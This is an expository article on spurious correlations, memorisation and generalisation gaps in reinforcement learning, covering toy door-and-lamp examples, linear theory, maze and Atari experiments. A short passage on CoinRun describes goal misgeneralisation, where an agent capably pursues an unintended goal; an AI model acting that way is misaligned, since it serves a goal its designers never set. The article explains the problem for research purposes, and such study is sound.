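# Spurious correlations in reinforcement learning: why agents that succeed in training environments fail in new ones

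## How an agent can succeed in training for the wrong reason

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, a simulated robot or a web browser, and receives a number, called the reward, that scores how well it is doing. Training adjusts the agent to collect as much reward as possible. An agent can reach a perfect score by relying on a feature that merely accompanies success in its training environments, such as a timer on the screen or the scenery behind a game character. The link between that feature and success is a spurious correlation. In a new environment where the link does not hold, the agent may perform worse, sometimes no better than guessing.

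The standard mathematical description of such a task is the Markov decision process. At each moment the environment is in some state, meaning all the facts that, together with the agent's next action, determine the probability of each outcome. The agent usually receives less information than this, called an observation. In a platform game, the state includes the position and speed of every monster, but the observation may be only a picture of the screen. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and in modern systems it is a neural network. Training changes the policy to raise the total reward the agent can expect over an episode, which is one run from start to finish.

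In many environments, a program generates each level, or layout, from a random seed, and the same seed always gives the same level. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) treats the seed as a "context" that stays fixed during an episode and changes only between episodes. Researchers can therefore test an agent fairly by training it on some seeds, stopping all learning, and measuring its reward on seeds it has not seen, which is called zero-shot testing. In Procgen, a suite of games with generated levels, the usual protocol is to train on 200 levels of a game and test on the full range. Researchers in supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples, have long kept test data separate from training data. Much RL research instead scored policies on the same environments used to train them, where following an accidental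 cue does not lower an agent's score.

The generalisation gap is an agent's average reward on the training levels minus its average reward on the whole population of levels, which researchers estimate from unseen levels. An agent can have a small gap and still perform badly. Kirk and colleagues give the example of a policy that acts at random, which does equally badly everywhere and so has a gap of about zero. They recommend looking at test performance first and using the gap as a supplement.

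### The red lamp

Suppose each level is a room with four doors, one of which is the exit. The episode ends when the agent walks through a door, with a reward of 1 for the exit and 0 for any other door. An exit sign hangs on the correct door, and the designer of the training rooms always put a red lamp over that door too. A policy that follows the sign and a policy that walks to the lamp would both earn a reward of 1 in every training room.

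In the test rooms the lamp hangs over one of the four doors at random. The sign-reader still scores 100%. The lamp-follower gets out only when the lamp is over the exit, which is one room in four, so it scores about 25% and has a generalisation gap of 75 percentage points. A policy that picks doors blindly also scores 25%, but it does so in both training and the test, so its gap is zero. The size of the failure depends on the test as well as the policy. If the lamp always hung over a wrong door, the lamp-follower would score 0%, worse than blind choice.

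The lamp is a spurious feature, a part of the observation that is correlated with success in training but may not be elsewhere. The sign is an invariant feature, one whose relation to the right action is the same in every environment under consideration. If the signs were swapped in some of those environments, the sign would be spurious too. *Invariant Policy Optimization* (2020), which proposes a training method meant to discard spurious features, says the agent should learn to represent the "causes of successful actions".

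In the survey *Causal Reinforcement Learning*, Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2023) trace such correlations to two causal structures, a hidden common cause and selection. The builder's wiring plan is a hidden common cause, since it determined where both the exit and the lamp would go. Selection would occur if the builder placed lamps at random but kept for training only the rooms where lamp and exit matched. The correlation in those rooms would also be perfect, even though nothing connected the lamp to the exit.

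A spurious correlation can also arise by chance if the training set is small. If lamps are placed at random, the chance that the lamp marks the exit in all three of three rooms is 1 in 64, and in all ten of ten rooms about one in a million. But a real observation contains many more details than one lamp, so in a handful of levels, one of them may well match the exit by chance.

### Memorisation, distraction and reliance on a cue

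An agent can score poorly on unseen levels without having followed a spurious cue. It may have memorised the training levels, learning something like "in the room with the chipped tile, take the left-hand door" rather than a rule that applies to new levels. Or it may suffer from distraction, a fall in performance caused by irrelevant input that was never correlated with success in training. For example, the agent may read the sign correctly until someone covers the walls with unfamiliar posters. Discussions of "overfitting" in RL often fail to distinguish these problems from the lamp-follower's failure, though each calls for different experiments.

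The table gives the percentage scores that four idealised policies would get in the four-door rooms. "Unseen rooms" here have new layouts but familiar walls. The memorising policy recognises a room by its floor.

| Policy | Training rooms | Unseen rooms, lamp over the exit | Training rooms, lamp moved at random | Training rooms, new posters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the sign | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
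| Follows the lamp | 100 | 100 | 25 | 100 |
| Remembers each room | 100 | 25 | 100 | 100 |
| Reads the sign, but posters disrupt it | 100 | 100 | 100 | below 100 |

To detect memorisation, an experimenter keeps every useful regularity and changes only which levels the agent meets. A stricter test removes the regularities from training, so the rooms have no sign or lamp, and each room's exit position is chosen at random but stays fixed. Any training score clearly above 25% must then come from remembering individual rooms. To detect distraction, the experimenter adds input that was never informative and compares the results with those from the clean rooms.

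Testing whether an agent relies on a cue requires an intervention, a deliberate change to one feature while the rest is held fixed. Here the experimenter moves the lamp and leaves the sign, the exit and the room alone. The score alone is still weak evidence, because the lamp's unfamiliar position might simply disrupt the policy. Recording which door the agent chooses helps, because an agent that follows the lamp goes to it in every room, while a disrupted agent that reads the sign has no particular reason to end up there. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) applies the same kind of test outside games. It adds a formatting cue that had accompanied web-search questions to a mathematics question, and checks whether a language-model agent now uses the search tool instead of running code.

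Researchers cannot make these distinctions with the most common test in the field. If the lamp and the exit both vary at random across unseen rooms, the lamp-follower and the memorising policy each score 25%. Kirk and colleagues criticise benchmarks that consist purely of generated levels for a related reason. A seed has no internal structure, so the researcher can choose how many levels to train on but cannot vary one factor by itself without labelling the levels or taking the generator apart. They favour environments that generate some of the detail but let the researcher control the important factors.

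Some papers do distinguish distraction from reliance on a cue. *Disentangling Recognition and Decision Regrets* (2024) separates irrelevant features, which should not affect the decision, from spurious features, which were correlated with performance during training. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) contrast their work with earlier benchmarks in which the background merely changed. They require the background to be correlated with the agent's progress and build a formal model around that requirement. Real networks don't always fit a single row of the table. The same policy may use the sign in most rooms, rely on the lamp where the sign is hard to see, and have memorized a few rooms.

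### CoinRun

Several experiments on this subject use CoinRun, a platform game that Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues designed to measure generalisation and introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2019). The agent controls a character that starts at the far left of a level, and a single coin lies at the far right. Fixed and moving obstacles stand between them, and touching one kills the character. The only reward in the game is a fixed amount for collecting the coin. A level ends when the character collects the coin or dies, or after 1,000 time steps. The game generates each level from a seed, so researchers can produce as many levels as they like and hold some back for testing.

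Because the coin always lies at the right-hand end of the level, a policy that heads for the coin and one that runs to the end can earn the same reward. This kind of ambiguity can lead to an agent that still acts capably in a new environment but pursues something other than the rewarded goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

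### What acting changes

Researchers knew that image classifiers use backgrounds as shortcuts before they studied the same problem in agents. In an example from Deng and colleagues, dogs appear with grass so often in the training pictures that the classifier labels a picture of grass as a dog.

An agent can learn a spurious correlation even though, unlike a classifier, it influences what it sees next. Trying a door gives it better evidence of what that door does than a record of what happened to other people. Deng and colleagues reject the argument that this protects agents that learn from their own current behaviour, because such an agent experiments with its actions but not with everything else in view. In the four-door rooms, it can try every door and learn correctly which one leads out, but the lamp always hangs above that door and the agent has no action that moves it. More exploration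 of the same rooms only adds cases in which the lamp hangs above the correct door.

*Bad Habits* (2023) argues that agents may help create spurious correlations through their own actions. An agent that always takes the same route reaches each corner at the same time in every episode, so it can use a clock to decide when to turn as long as it keeps to that route. This correlation can arise without a designer building it into the level. Mistakes are also more serious for an agent than for a classifier, because one wrong turn can lead to a part of the level where the agent has no experience.

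### The claim and the papers behind it

Researchers now treat this danger as an established fact and cite a standard pair of papers for it. Zhang, Lyle and colleagues (2020) do so in the introduction to *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs*, a paper on learning representations that carry over between environments with the same underlying rules but different observations. They write that in the worst case training environments may contain spurious correlations that will be absent at test time, "causing catastrophic failures in generalization", and cite "Zhang et al., 2018a" and "Song et al., 2020".

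The sentence is more careful than many that echo it, since it is limited to a worst case and to what environments may contain. It sets no threshold for "catastrophic". The lamp-follower's fall from a perfect score to chance could reasonably qualify, but the word is also used where nobody has identified a cue. Cobbe and colleagues write that agents that have mastered ten levels of a video game "often fail catastrophically when first encountering the eleventh". That is a large generalisation gap, and memorisation would explain it as well as a correlated cue would. To support the claim that a correlated cue led to catastrophic failure, a study has to show both that performance fell sharply and that the cue caused the fall.

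"Song et al., 2020" is the paper by Song and colleagues on observational overfitting, which first circulated in 2019 and appeared at a conference the next year. "Zhang et al. 2018" could be any of three papers. Chiyuan Zhang led one of them, *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues), which uses randomly generated mazes. Amy Zhang, who also led the 2020 paper that makes the claim, led the other two. *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ballas and Pineau) varies the number of random seeds in training, mainly on simulated control tasks. *Natural Environment Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wu and Pineau) brings natural images into RL tasks and puts real video behind existing games.

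The letter after the year does not reliably identify a paper, because each bibliography assigns its own letters. In the reference list of Zhang, Lyle and colleagues, "2018a" is the paper with the video backgrounds and "2018b" is the one with the mazes. Cobbe and colleagues also use "2018b" for the mazes, but their "2018a" is the study of seeds and control tasks. Song and colleagues use "2018b" for the video backgrounds and "2018c" for the mazes. A reader who looks up one paper's citation in another's bibliography can therefore find the wrong experiment, and only the full title identifies the right one.

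## Why training reward cannot reveal which feature is used

Song and colleagues, whose paper is one half of the standard citation, built a mathematical model of the problem. It starts from one decision problem whose states, actions, rewards and rules never change. Levels differ only in what the agent sees. In the level labelled θ (theta), an agent in state s receives the observation

φ_θ(s) = h(f(s), g_θ(s))

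The function f produces the part of the observation that means the same thing in every level, such as the game character, the monsters and the items. g_θ produces the part that changes from level to level, such as the background. h combines them, for instance by drawing the character over the background or, more simply, by joining two lists of numbers end to end. In the four-door rooms, f would produce the sign, g_θ would produce the lamp, and θ would determine where the lamp hangs relative to the exit.

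Write R_θ(π) for the average reward that a policy π earns per episode in level θ. Training takes m levels, θ₁ to θ_m, at random from some population. In this notation the generalisation gap is

gap(π) = (1/m) Σ R_θᵢ(π) − E[R_θ(π)]

where E is the average over the whole population. A policy that ignores g_θ behaves identically in every level, so its gap is zero. Any gap must therefore come from the policy's response to g_θ. The same inference would fail in CoinRun, where the layout changes along with the scenery.

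### Two weights

In the smallest version of the model, the state is a single number s, and the right action is k·s for some fixed nonzero k. The agent sees s and θs, where θ is 1 or −1 depending on the level. Its action is a weighted sum of the two, k₁·s + k₂·θs. The loss, which is the negative of the reward, is half the squared difference between this action and the right one, averaged over states scaled so that s² averages 1.

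If every training level has θ = 1, the agent always sees the same number twice. Its action is (k₁ + k₂)s and its loss is ½(k₁ + k₂ − k)², so every pair of weights that sums to k is optimal. The table compares three such pairs with an agent that does nothing.

| Weights (k₁, k₂) | Action at θ = 1 | Action at θ = −1 | Loss at θ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (k, 0) | ks | ks | 0 |
| (k/2, k/2) | ks | 0 | k²/2 |
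| (0, k) | ks | −ks | 2k² |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | k²/2 |

The first three policies take the same action in every training state, so longer training, more training states or a more precise measurement of reward cannot distinguish them. The same problem arises with nonlinear policies, because any two policies that respond identically to every training observation earn the same training reward.

The training algorithm and its starting point determine which pair of weights the agent learns. Gradient descent repeatedly moves each weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss. The slope of the loss is k₁ + k₂ − k with respect to both weights, so each step changes them by the same amount. If they start at zero, both stop at k/2. The trained agent is perfect at θ = 1 and does nothing at θ = −1.

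Equal steps also leave the difference k₁ − k₂ at its initial value, d. Training ends at k₁ = (k + d)/2 and k₂ = (k − d)/2, so the weight on the cue is zero only if d happened to equal k. Training at θ = 1 does not change the agent's action at θ = −1, which remains (k₁ − k₂)s = d·s.

The split is even because the two numbers are equally large. If the agent saw s and 3θs instead, gradient descent from zero would make the cue account for nine-tenths of the action in training, and at θ = −1 the action would be −0.8ks, when the correct action is ks.

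Including levels with θ = −1 in training removes the ambiguity. With equal numbers of both kinds, the loss becomes ½[(k₁ − k)² + k₂²], which is zero only at k₁ = k and k₂ = 0. That remains the only optimum when these levels are rare, but gradient descent takes much longer to reach it. If 1% of the levels have θ = −1, the error in k₁ − k₂ shrinks 99 times more slowly than the error in k₁ + k₂. An agent that starts at k₁ = k₂ = 0 will first pass close to k₁ = k₂ = k/2, where its training loss has fallen by about 99% and someone watching the reward could reasonably stop training.

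*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports a similar difficulty with neural agents, though slow convergence need not be the reason. Agents trained on levels in their natural proportions could learn the wrong goal when few levels distinguished it from the right one. At some of the same proportions, agents learned the right goal when the training method chose the distinguishing levels more often.

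### The linear-quadratic proof

Song and colleagues extend the argument to the linear-quadratic regulator, a standard control problem in which the next state depends linearly on the current state and the action, and the cost is quadratic. Suppose the matrix P maps the true state to the best action. With one training level, a policy that takes a share α of P from the invariant part of the observation and 1 − α from the part that changes is optimal for any value of α. In the two-weight example, α is k₁/k.

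The proof uses one-step episodes. The state s is a random vector of n numbers, the agent adds an action a to it, and the cost is ½‖s + a‖², so the right action is −s. The agent sees W_c·s, a list of n numbers, followed by W_θ·s, a much longer list of p numbers. W_c is the same in every level, and W_θ is random for each one. Both matrices preserve lengths, so either list alone would be enough to work out the state. The policy is a matrix K that multiplies the whole observation.

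An observation has n + p coordinates, but within one level the observations vary in only n independent directions, because the n numbers in s determine everything else. Gradient descent changes K only along those directions. In the other p directions the loss is flat, and K keeps its initial values. If those values were drawn from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, K almost certainly has some component in the flat directions, and that component affects the agent's actions in a new level, where observations lie in different directions. Each additional training level adds n more directions in which gradient descent can change K. Strictly, gradient descent leaves the difference between the W_c and W_θ components of K fixed, just as it did k₁ − k₂ above, although the appendix describes the W_θ component itself as the part gradient descent cannot remove.

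The theorem gives the expected cost on new levels after training on m levels. Training cost is zero, so this is also the generalisation gap. It has two terms. The first simplifies to

n(1 + nm/p) / [2(m + 1)²]

and is the whole cost if K starts at zero. The second comes from the initial weights, whose standard deviation is ψ (psi):

(ψ²n²/2) · [(m + 2)/(m + 1) − m²n/((m + 1)p)]

The table shows the calculation of the total for n = 10 and p = 1,000, the default values in the paper's plots. An agent that does nothing would have an expected cost of 5.

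| Training levels | Weights start at zero | ψ = 0.1 | ψ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.26 | 2.01 | 76.0 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 50.0 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.99 |

With ψ = 1 and ten levels, the trained agent does ten times worse than an agent that never acts. Almost all of this poor performance comes from the second term, which is noise left over from the random initial weights. The agent never learned to associate this noise with success, so it is more like distraction than like following the lamp. The first term measures the weight that training placed on the changing part. It falls quickly as levels are added but never reaches zero in the range the theorem covers, so there would be a gap even without random initial weights.

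That range is narrow because the theorem requires a linear policy, exact gradients, a small enough step size, p divisible by n, and at most p/n training levels. The matrices W_θ for the training levels must also be exactly perpendicular, which independent random draws would only approximate. The gap given by the formula does not keep growing with p, but in the authors' multi-step tests it grew with the size of the irrelevant part. They suspect that the more complicated shape of the multi-step cost adds to the problem.

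Longer episodes complicate the first term in particular, because it relies on a result from linear regression that gradient descent from zero finds the solution with the smallest weights. Razin, Alexander and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control*, proved that this can fail in control problems with many steps. In a system they built, the dynamics move the state through every coordinate in turn. An agent trained there from one starting state also learns how to act from all the others, approaching perfection as episodes get longer, and its weights are larger than the minimum. They also proved that an agent starting from zero weights learns nothing about directions its trajectories never enter. In the two-weight example, changes in s during an episode would not help, because the two numbers an agent observes at θ = 1 are always equal.

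### The Rademacher bound

Song and colleagues also put an upper limit on the gap, using a learning theory result that Wang, Zheng and colleagues proved in *On the Generalization Gap in Reparameterizable Reinforcement Learning* (2019). With probability at least 1 − δ, no policy in a given class has a gap larger than the Rademacher complexity of that class plus a term of order √(log(1/δ)/m).

Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of policies can fit noise. A coin toss marks each of the m training levels plus or minus, and a policy's score is its total reward on the plus levels minus its total on the minus levels, divided by m. The complexity is the highest score in the class for each set of tosses, averaged over many sets of tosses and many samples of levels. It will be high if the class contains policies that recognise individual levels by their backgrounds, since one of them can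 do well on the plus levels and badly on the minus levels.

A policy that ignores g_θ earns the same reward in every environment, so the random plus and minus signs cancel on average. Song and colleagues conclude that a class containing only such policies has zero complexity. This holds exactly only if all the policies earn the same reward as one another. If some are better than others, choosing a good policy when most signs are plus and a bad one when most are minus gives a small positive complexity that shrinks like 1/√m. In both cases, each policy's generalization gap is exactly zero.

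The bound gives no reason to expect training to produce a policy that ignores g_θ. A network that receives the whole observation can respond to all of it, so the relevant policy class is much larger and has higher complexity.

The gap also depends on which population the new levels come from. If θ is 1 throughout the population, even the weights (0, k) have no gap, and they fail at θ = −1 because the population has changed. Wang and colleagues call this external error, as opposed to intrinsic error, which comes from a limited sample. As with the randomly placed lamps, chance rarely makes one particular cue hold perfectly across many levels, so external error is the more likely explanation when such a cue fails.

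### Uncertainty about the environment

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, offer a different explanation. Many possible environments match on a small set of training levels but differ elsewhere. At test time the agent doesn't know which of these environments it is in, so its problem is partially observed even when each observation shows the complete state. The paper calls this problem an epistemic POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process). If the probabilities assigned to the possible environments are right, a policy's expected reward in this problem equals its expected reward at test time. Standard RL instead looks for the best policy on the training levels, as though nothing were hidden from the agent.

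The paper's main example is a guessing game. In each episode, the agent sees one picture of a piece of clothing and has to name its category out of ten. A correct guess ends the episode with no penalty. A wrong guess brings a penalty of 1, and the agent must guess again from the same picture, up to 20 guesses in total. A standard agent was trained on 10,000 pictures, for which the best policy is to name the right category on the first guess. On a new picture, the trained agent names the category it rates highest. If that is wrong, it repeats the same answer until the episode ends, because the picture has not changed and the policy has no memory.

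Suppose the first guess is right for 90% of new pictures. The agent that repeats its guess scores −2 on average, because it loses 20 points on one picture in ten. An agent that guesses at random after a first mistake scores about −0.9. One that never repeats a wrong answer scores −0.5, even if it chooses among the other nine categories at random. All three score 0 on the training pictures. In the paper's experiment, both alternatives also did better than the standard agent on new pictures.

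Elimination is the best strategy here, provided the agent tries the likeliest categories first. An agent without memory does best by choosing at random, giving each category a probability proportional to the square root of its chance of being right. If two categories have chances of 80% and 20%, it should pick them two-thirds and one-third of the time. It then makes 0.8 wrong guesses on average, compared with 4 for an agent that repeats the likelier answer 20 times.

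In *Why generalization in RL is difficult*, an article based on the paper, Ghosh (2021) calls the return after a wrong first guess "catastrophically low". This failure needs no spurious cue, since the relation between pictures and categories is the same in training and testing. The agent fails because it cannot recover from an ordinary mistake. Ghosh describes the same behaviour in a maze, where an agent that walks into a wall may keep walking into it. An inability to recover from mistakes can therefore cause a severe drop in reward on new levels, as memorisation and distraction can.

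In the two-weight example, good and bad policies earned the same training reward, but a bad policy can also earn more than a good one. In another of the paper's examples, a robot has to find the otters in a zoo. It can look through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a map. After enough practice it reads the maps of the training zoos perfectly, so using the map earns more reward in training. If it misreads more than 5% of new maps, looking through the windows would work better in new zoos.

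A policy can even be optimal in nearly every consistent environment and still be a poor choice. One of the paper's proofs uses a risky action that earns 1 per step in environment A and loses c per step in environment B, alongside a safe action that earns nothing. If B has a probability of 1% and c is 200, always taking the risky action is optimal with 99% probability, but it loses 1.01 per step on average. Choosing between the two actions at random loses half as much. The paper concludes that standard training can do arbitrarily badly compared with the best policy, but this result depends on there being no limit on the size of the rare penalty c.

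Ghosh and colleagues point out that the difficulty disappears if one policy is optimal in every environment consistent with the training levels. In Song and colleagues' linear model such a policy exists, because the invariant part of the observation is enough to choose the right action in every level. Their agent fails because the algorithm selects a different policy with the same training reward. It could do better without memory by giving the changing part no weight. The agent in the guessing game, by contrast, needs a way to change its answer, which removing a cue from the picture would not provide.

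The two explanations combine if the agent does not know which part of the observation is reliable. Levels with θ = 1 are equally consistent with the first number being reliable and with the second being reliable. When the numbers first disagree, no fixed response is right in both cases. An agent with several attempts could follow one number, check the reward and then switch, but in a one-step episode it has only one attempt, so the outcome depends on whatever preference it brought from training.

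### From linear policies to deep networks

The two-weight example makes the cue perfectly reliable in training. Real cues often have exceptions, and in linear models these exceptions affect how much the model relies on the cue. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, studied linear regression with a useful feature and a partly correlated cue. Given enough data and no penalty on the size of the weights, the model on average does not rely on the cue. Researchers often add such a penalty to reduce overfitting, but it makes the model rely on the cue again, because splitting weight between correlated features keeps the weights small. In the two-weight example, (k/2, k/2) has half the sum of squares of (k, 0). They also proved that the penalty giving the lowest loss on ordinary test data lies in a range where a stronger penalty increases reliance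 on the cue. Tuning the penalty on held-out data from the training population can therefore leave the model more dependent on the cue than it would be with no penalty.

Neural networks, however, use imperfect cues even when the invariant feature is enough to determine the answer. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, observe that this would not happen in the simplest linear setting. Suppose cows mostly appear on grass and camels mostly on sand, and each photograph is reduced to two numbers, one for the animal's shape and one for the background. The linear classifier that separates the two animals by the widest margin ignores the background. The paper traces the failure of real classifiers to two kinds of imbalance that the correlation creates in the data, one geometric and one statistical, and demonstrates the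 effects of both in networks trained on altered image sets. These experiments used image classifiers rather than RL agents.

Gradient descent also does not have to preserve the difference between any fixed pair of weights in a deep network, where the layers change together and the early ones determine which features the later ones receive. When several policies earn the same reward, training could favour one that uses the cue or one that uses the invariant feature. Song and colleagues found that adding linear layers to a linear policy reduced the gap in their control problems, even though the extra layers do not let it represent any new policies. The set of optimal policies stayed the same, but training picked a different one.

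Upper bounds on the generalisation gap are little help for very large networks. Wang and colleagues derive a bound for smooth environments, but it grows with the number of parameters, and they acknowledge that it does not explain why very large networks generalise. Song and colleagues write in a summary of their paper that "our theoretical understanding of deep RL generalization is poor".

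## The three 2018 studies by Zhang and co-authors: random mazes, random seeds and video backgrounds

In the two-weight example, policies with identical training rewards behave very differently in a new level. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues found the same thing in neural networks trained on mazes. In the ordinary version of the game, their agents reached the highest possible training reward no matter how few mazes they trained on, but their reward on new mazes ranged from the maximum to below zero.

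### Random mazes

Each maze is a grid containing five objects. Two diamonds are worth 1 point each, two hazards subtract 1 point each, and a key is worth 0.1 points and ends the episode. An agent loses 1 point if it has not taken the key within 200 steps, and 0.01 points each time it tries to walk into a wall. Perfect play earns 2.1 points, walking straight to the key while avoiding everything else earns 0.1, and standing still for the whole episode earns −1.

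A seed determines the layout of each maze. The simplest version is an empty room of 9 by 9 squares. The other two are 13 by 13, one with eight scattered obstacles and one with walls that form corridors. The agent receives the positions of the walls, the objects and itself as separate layers of an image. The image shows the complete state and has no scenery or timer that a designer could have tied to success.

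The researchers trained agents on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 mazes, while a separate copy of each agent played unseen mazes without learning from them. Because an unlucky start can make training fail, they ran 20 training jobs for each condition and reported the best few, chosen by training reward alone. The table gives averages over the top three jobs in the empty room. The first number in each pair is for fully connected networks, in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. The second is for convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in the grid. In the two right-hand columns, the objects' rewards had random signs during training.

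| Training mazes | Training reward | Test reward | Training reward, random signs | Test reward after random signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 / 2.1 | −0.6 / −0.1 | 2.1 / 2.1 | −0.4 / −0.6 |
| 100 | 2.1 / 2.1 | 0.9 / 1.2 | 2.0 / 2.1 | −0.4 / −0.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 / 2.1 | 1.6 / 2.0 | 2.0 / 2.0 | −0.2 / −0.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 / 2.1 | 1.9 / 2.1 | 1.3 / 1.2 | −0.1 / −0.1 |

With ten training mazes, both kinds of agent did worse on new mazes than an agent that just walked to the key. The generalisation gap was 2.7 points for the fully connected networks and 2.2 for the convolutional ones. The difference between their test scores, −0.6 and −0.1, may not mean much, because averages over three agents are noisy. For example, fully connected agents trained on ten mazes scored higher, at −0.2, when a fifth of the signs in training were wrong, although bad training data is unlikely to have helped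 them.

The gap shrank as the number of training mazes grew, and with 10,000 mazes it was zero to one decimal place for the convolutional agents. Mazes with corridors required more training levels than the empty room, over 1,000 according to the paper.

In recorded episodes, an agent trained on ten corridor mazes played one of them almost perfectly. In an unseen maze, it took a diamond near its starting point, then stayed in the same corner until time ran out, losing points by walking into walls. Part of the low test reward therefore came from an inability to recover, as in Ghosh's account of an agent that keeps walking into a wall. These episodes were chosen as illustrations, so they don't show how often each behaviour occurred.

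The type of network affected test reward even when training reward was the same. With 1,000 training mazes, convolutional and fully connected agents both earned 2.1 in training, but the convolutional agents earned 2.0 on the test and the fully connected ones 1.6. A diamond is worth the same wherever it lies, so it helps that a convolutional network can apply what it learns about a diamond in one corner to the rest of the room. A fully connected network has to learn much of this separately for each position.

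To test whether the convolutional networks did better only because they were worse at memorising, the researchers trained larger ones. With random signs and 10,000 mazes, the larger networks earned 1.6 in training, more than the fully connected networks' 1.3. They still did better on ordinary unseen mazes, earning 2.0 after 1,000 training mazes. A network can therefore have a large capacity to memorise and still learn a general rule when the task has one that suits the network's structure.

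### Flipping the rewards

The random signs come from a test designed to measure memorisation directly. Before training, the researchers flipped the sign of each object's reward with probability p. The maze's seed determined the flips, so a diamond that subtracted points in one maze did so every time the agent returned to it. The researchers rescaled the rewards to keep the maximum at 2.1 and discarded any maze in which every object had a negative reward. The test mazes kept their normal rewards.

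When p is 0.5, a diamond is as likely to subtract points as to add them, so the agent can't tell an object's value from its appearance. It can know what to collect only by recognising the maze. This is equivalent to the four-door rooms with no sign or lamp.

The agents remembered a great deal about the mazes, earning at least 2.0 in training on as many as 1,000 mazes with random signs. At 10,000 mazes, training reward fell to 1.3 and 1.2, still far above the negative reward the authors expect from an untrained agent. Average test reward was below zero in every case, as it had to be if the agents had learned nothing general about the objects.

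Agents could also combine a general rule with remembered exceptions. At p = 0.2, diamonds usually add points, but about one in five subtracts them. Agents trained on 100 such mazes had a perfect training reward of 2.1 and test rewards of 0.4 (fully connected) and 0.9 (convolutional). With 10,000 mazes, training rewards were lower, at 1.7 and 1.6, and test rewards were higher, at 1.4 and 1.5. The networks could learn every exception in 100 mazes but not in 10,000, and with the larger set they relied more on the rule that diamonds are good.

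Even an agent trained at p = 0.5 may learn something that carries over to new mazes, despite earning low reward on them. The researchers recorded one that had trained on 1,000 mazes with random signs. When they moved its starting point in one of those mazes, it still navigated easily and collected the objects that were valuable there. It had apparently learned how to navigate in general and memorised only which objects to collect.

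The flipped-reward test shows how much these networks can memorise, but they may not memorise as much when the rewards follow a rule. In the ordinary game, the agents' test rewards show that ten mazes were too few for them to learn a rule that worked in other mazes.

### Sticky actions, random starts and the Brute

Researchers who scored agents on the same games used for training already knew about memorisation and had ways to guard against it. Most games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s console, are deterministic in the standard research emulator. Each playthrough of a game starts in the same state, and the same sequence of button presses always has the same result. An algorithm can therefore earn a high score by finding one good sequence and replaying it without using the screen images.

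In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017), Machado, Bellemare and colleagues examined an algorithm called the Brute that does this deliberately. The Brute stores the histories it has tried in a tree and follows the best one so far, occasionally taking a random action to look for a better one. In an earlier comparison, it beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 Atari games.

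Machado and colleagues recommend sticky actions to expose such algorithms. At each step, the game has a fixed chance, usually 25%, of repeating the agent's previous command instead of carrying out the new one, so a memorised sequence soon stops matching the state of the game. The Brute's average score fell from 6,909 to 308 in Asterix and from 1,432 to 148 in Space Invaders. DQN, a neural-network agent that responds to the screen, went from 3,501 to 3,123 in Asterix and from 673 to 687 in Space Invaders.

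Random starts are another common safeguard. The agent begins after a random number of idle steps, or partway through a game recorded by a human. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues say that both sticky actions and random starts exposed the Brute, but the evidence for random starts is weaker. Machado and colleagues write that "Brute-like methods still perform well" with random starts, because the game remains deterministic after it has started.

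Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained agents in the mazes with 25% sticky actions, with random starting positions, and with both, but neither safeguard prevented memorisation. Although test reward improved a little, in the empty room the agents still fitted mazes with random signs almost perfectly. In the room with obstacles, using both safeguards made large numbers of random mazes harder to fit. In the corridor mazes, training scores hardly changed.

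The safeguards also failed to detect poor generalisation. The researchers trained agents normally, then added sticky actions or random starts while scoring them on their training mazes. Agents that did badly on unseen mazes still scored highly.

The reason is that the Brute memorises a sequence of actions, while a neural-network agent memorises what to do when the maze looks a certain way. If a sticky action pushes the network agent one square off its route, the maze looks almost the same as before. The agent has probably seen that exact view during training, when its actions were partly random, so it steps back and carries on. The authors call this kind of memory a "soft" lookup table.

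Even a stickiness of 99% did not stop the agent trained on 10 mazes. In the researchers' formula, the repeated command is the one the agent chose a step earlier, so each command arrives at most one step late, and walking through a maze with that delay is not very difficult. They also tried a harsher version in which the game repeats the last action it carried out, so an old command can persist for many steps. At high stickiness, this version pushed scores below zero for agents trained on 10 mazes and on 10,000 alike, so it made the task harder without showing which agents had learned a general rule.

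Random starting points sometimes exposed memorisation. When the researchers moved the ten-maze agent to another starting point in a corridor maze it had mastered, it stayed trapped in one corner for the whole episode and finished with a score of −1.34. A distant starting point changes what the agent sees much more than one misplaced step does. But random starts could not expose the agent that had learned to navigate while memorising the objects' values, since it could reach the right objects from anywhere. The researchers recommend testing on separate levels, even when the environment is already random.

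### Random seeds in control tasks

Zhang, Ballas and Pineau looked for the same problem in simulated control tasks, where the agent usually observes a list of positions and speeds. The random seed sets the starting state and, in some tasks, the position of a target. The researchers trained agents on between 1 and 100 seeds, tested them on 100 others, and averaged the results over five runs.

Agents often didn't need many seeds to avoid overfitting. In Acrobot, where the agent has to swing a two-link pendulum above a certain height, agents trained on a few seeds overfitted, but about ten seeds were enough to prevent it. In Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, agents showed no visible overfitting when they received four numbers describing the cart and pole, but they clearly overfitted when they received pictures instead.

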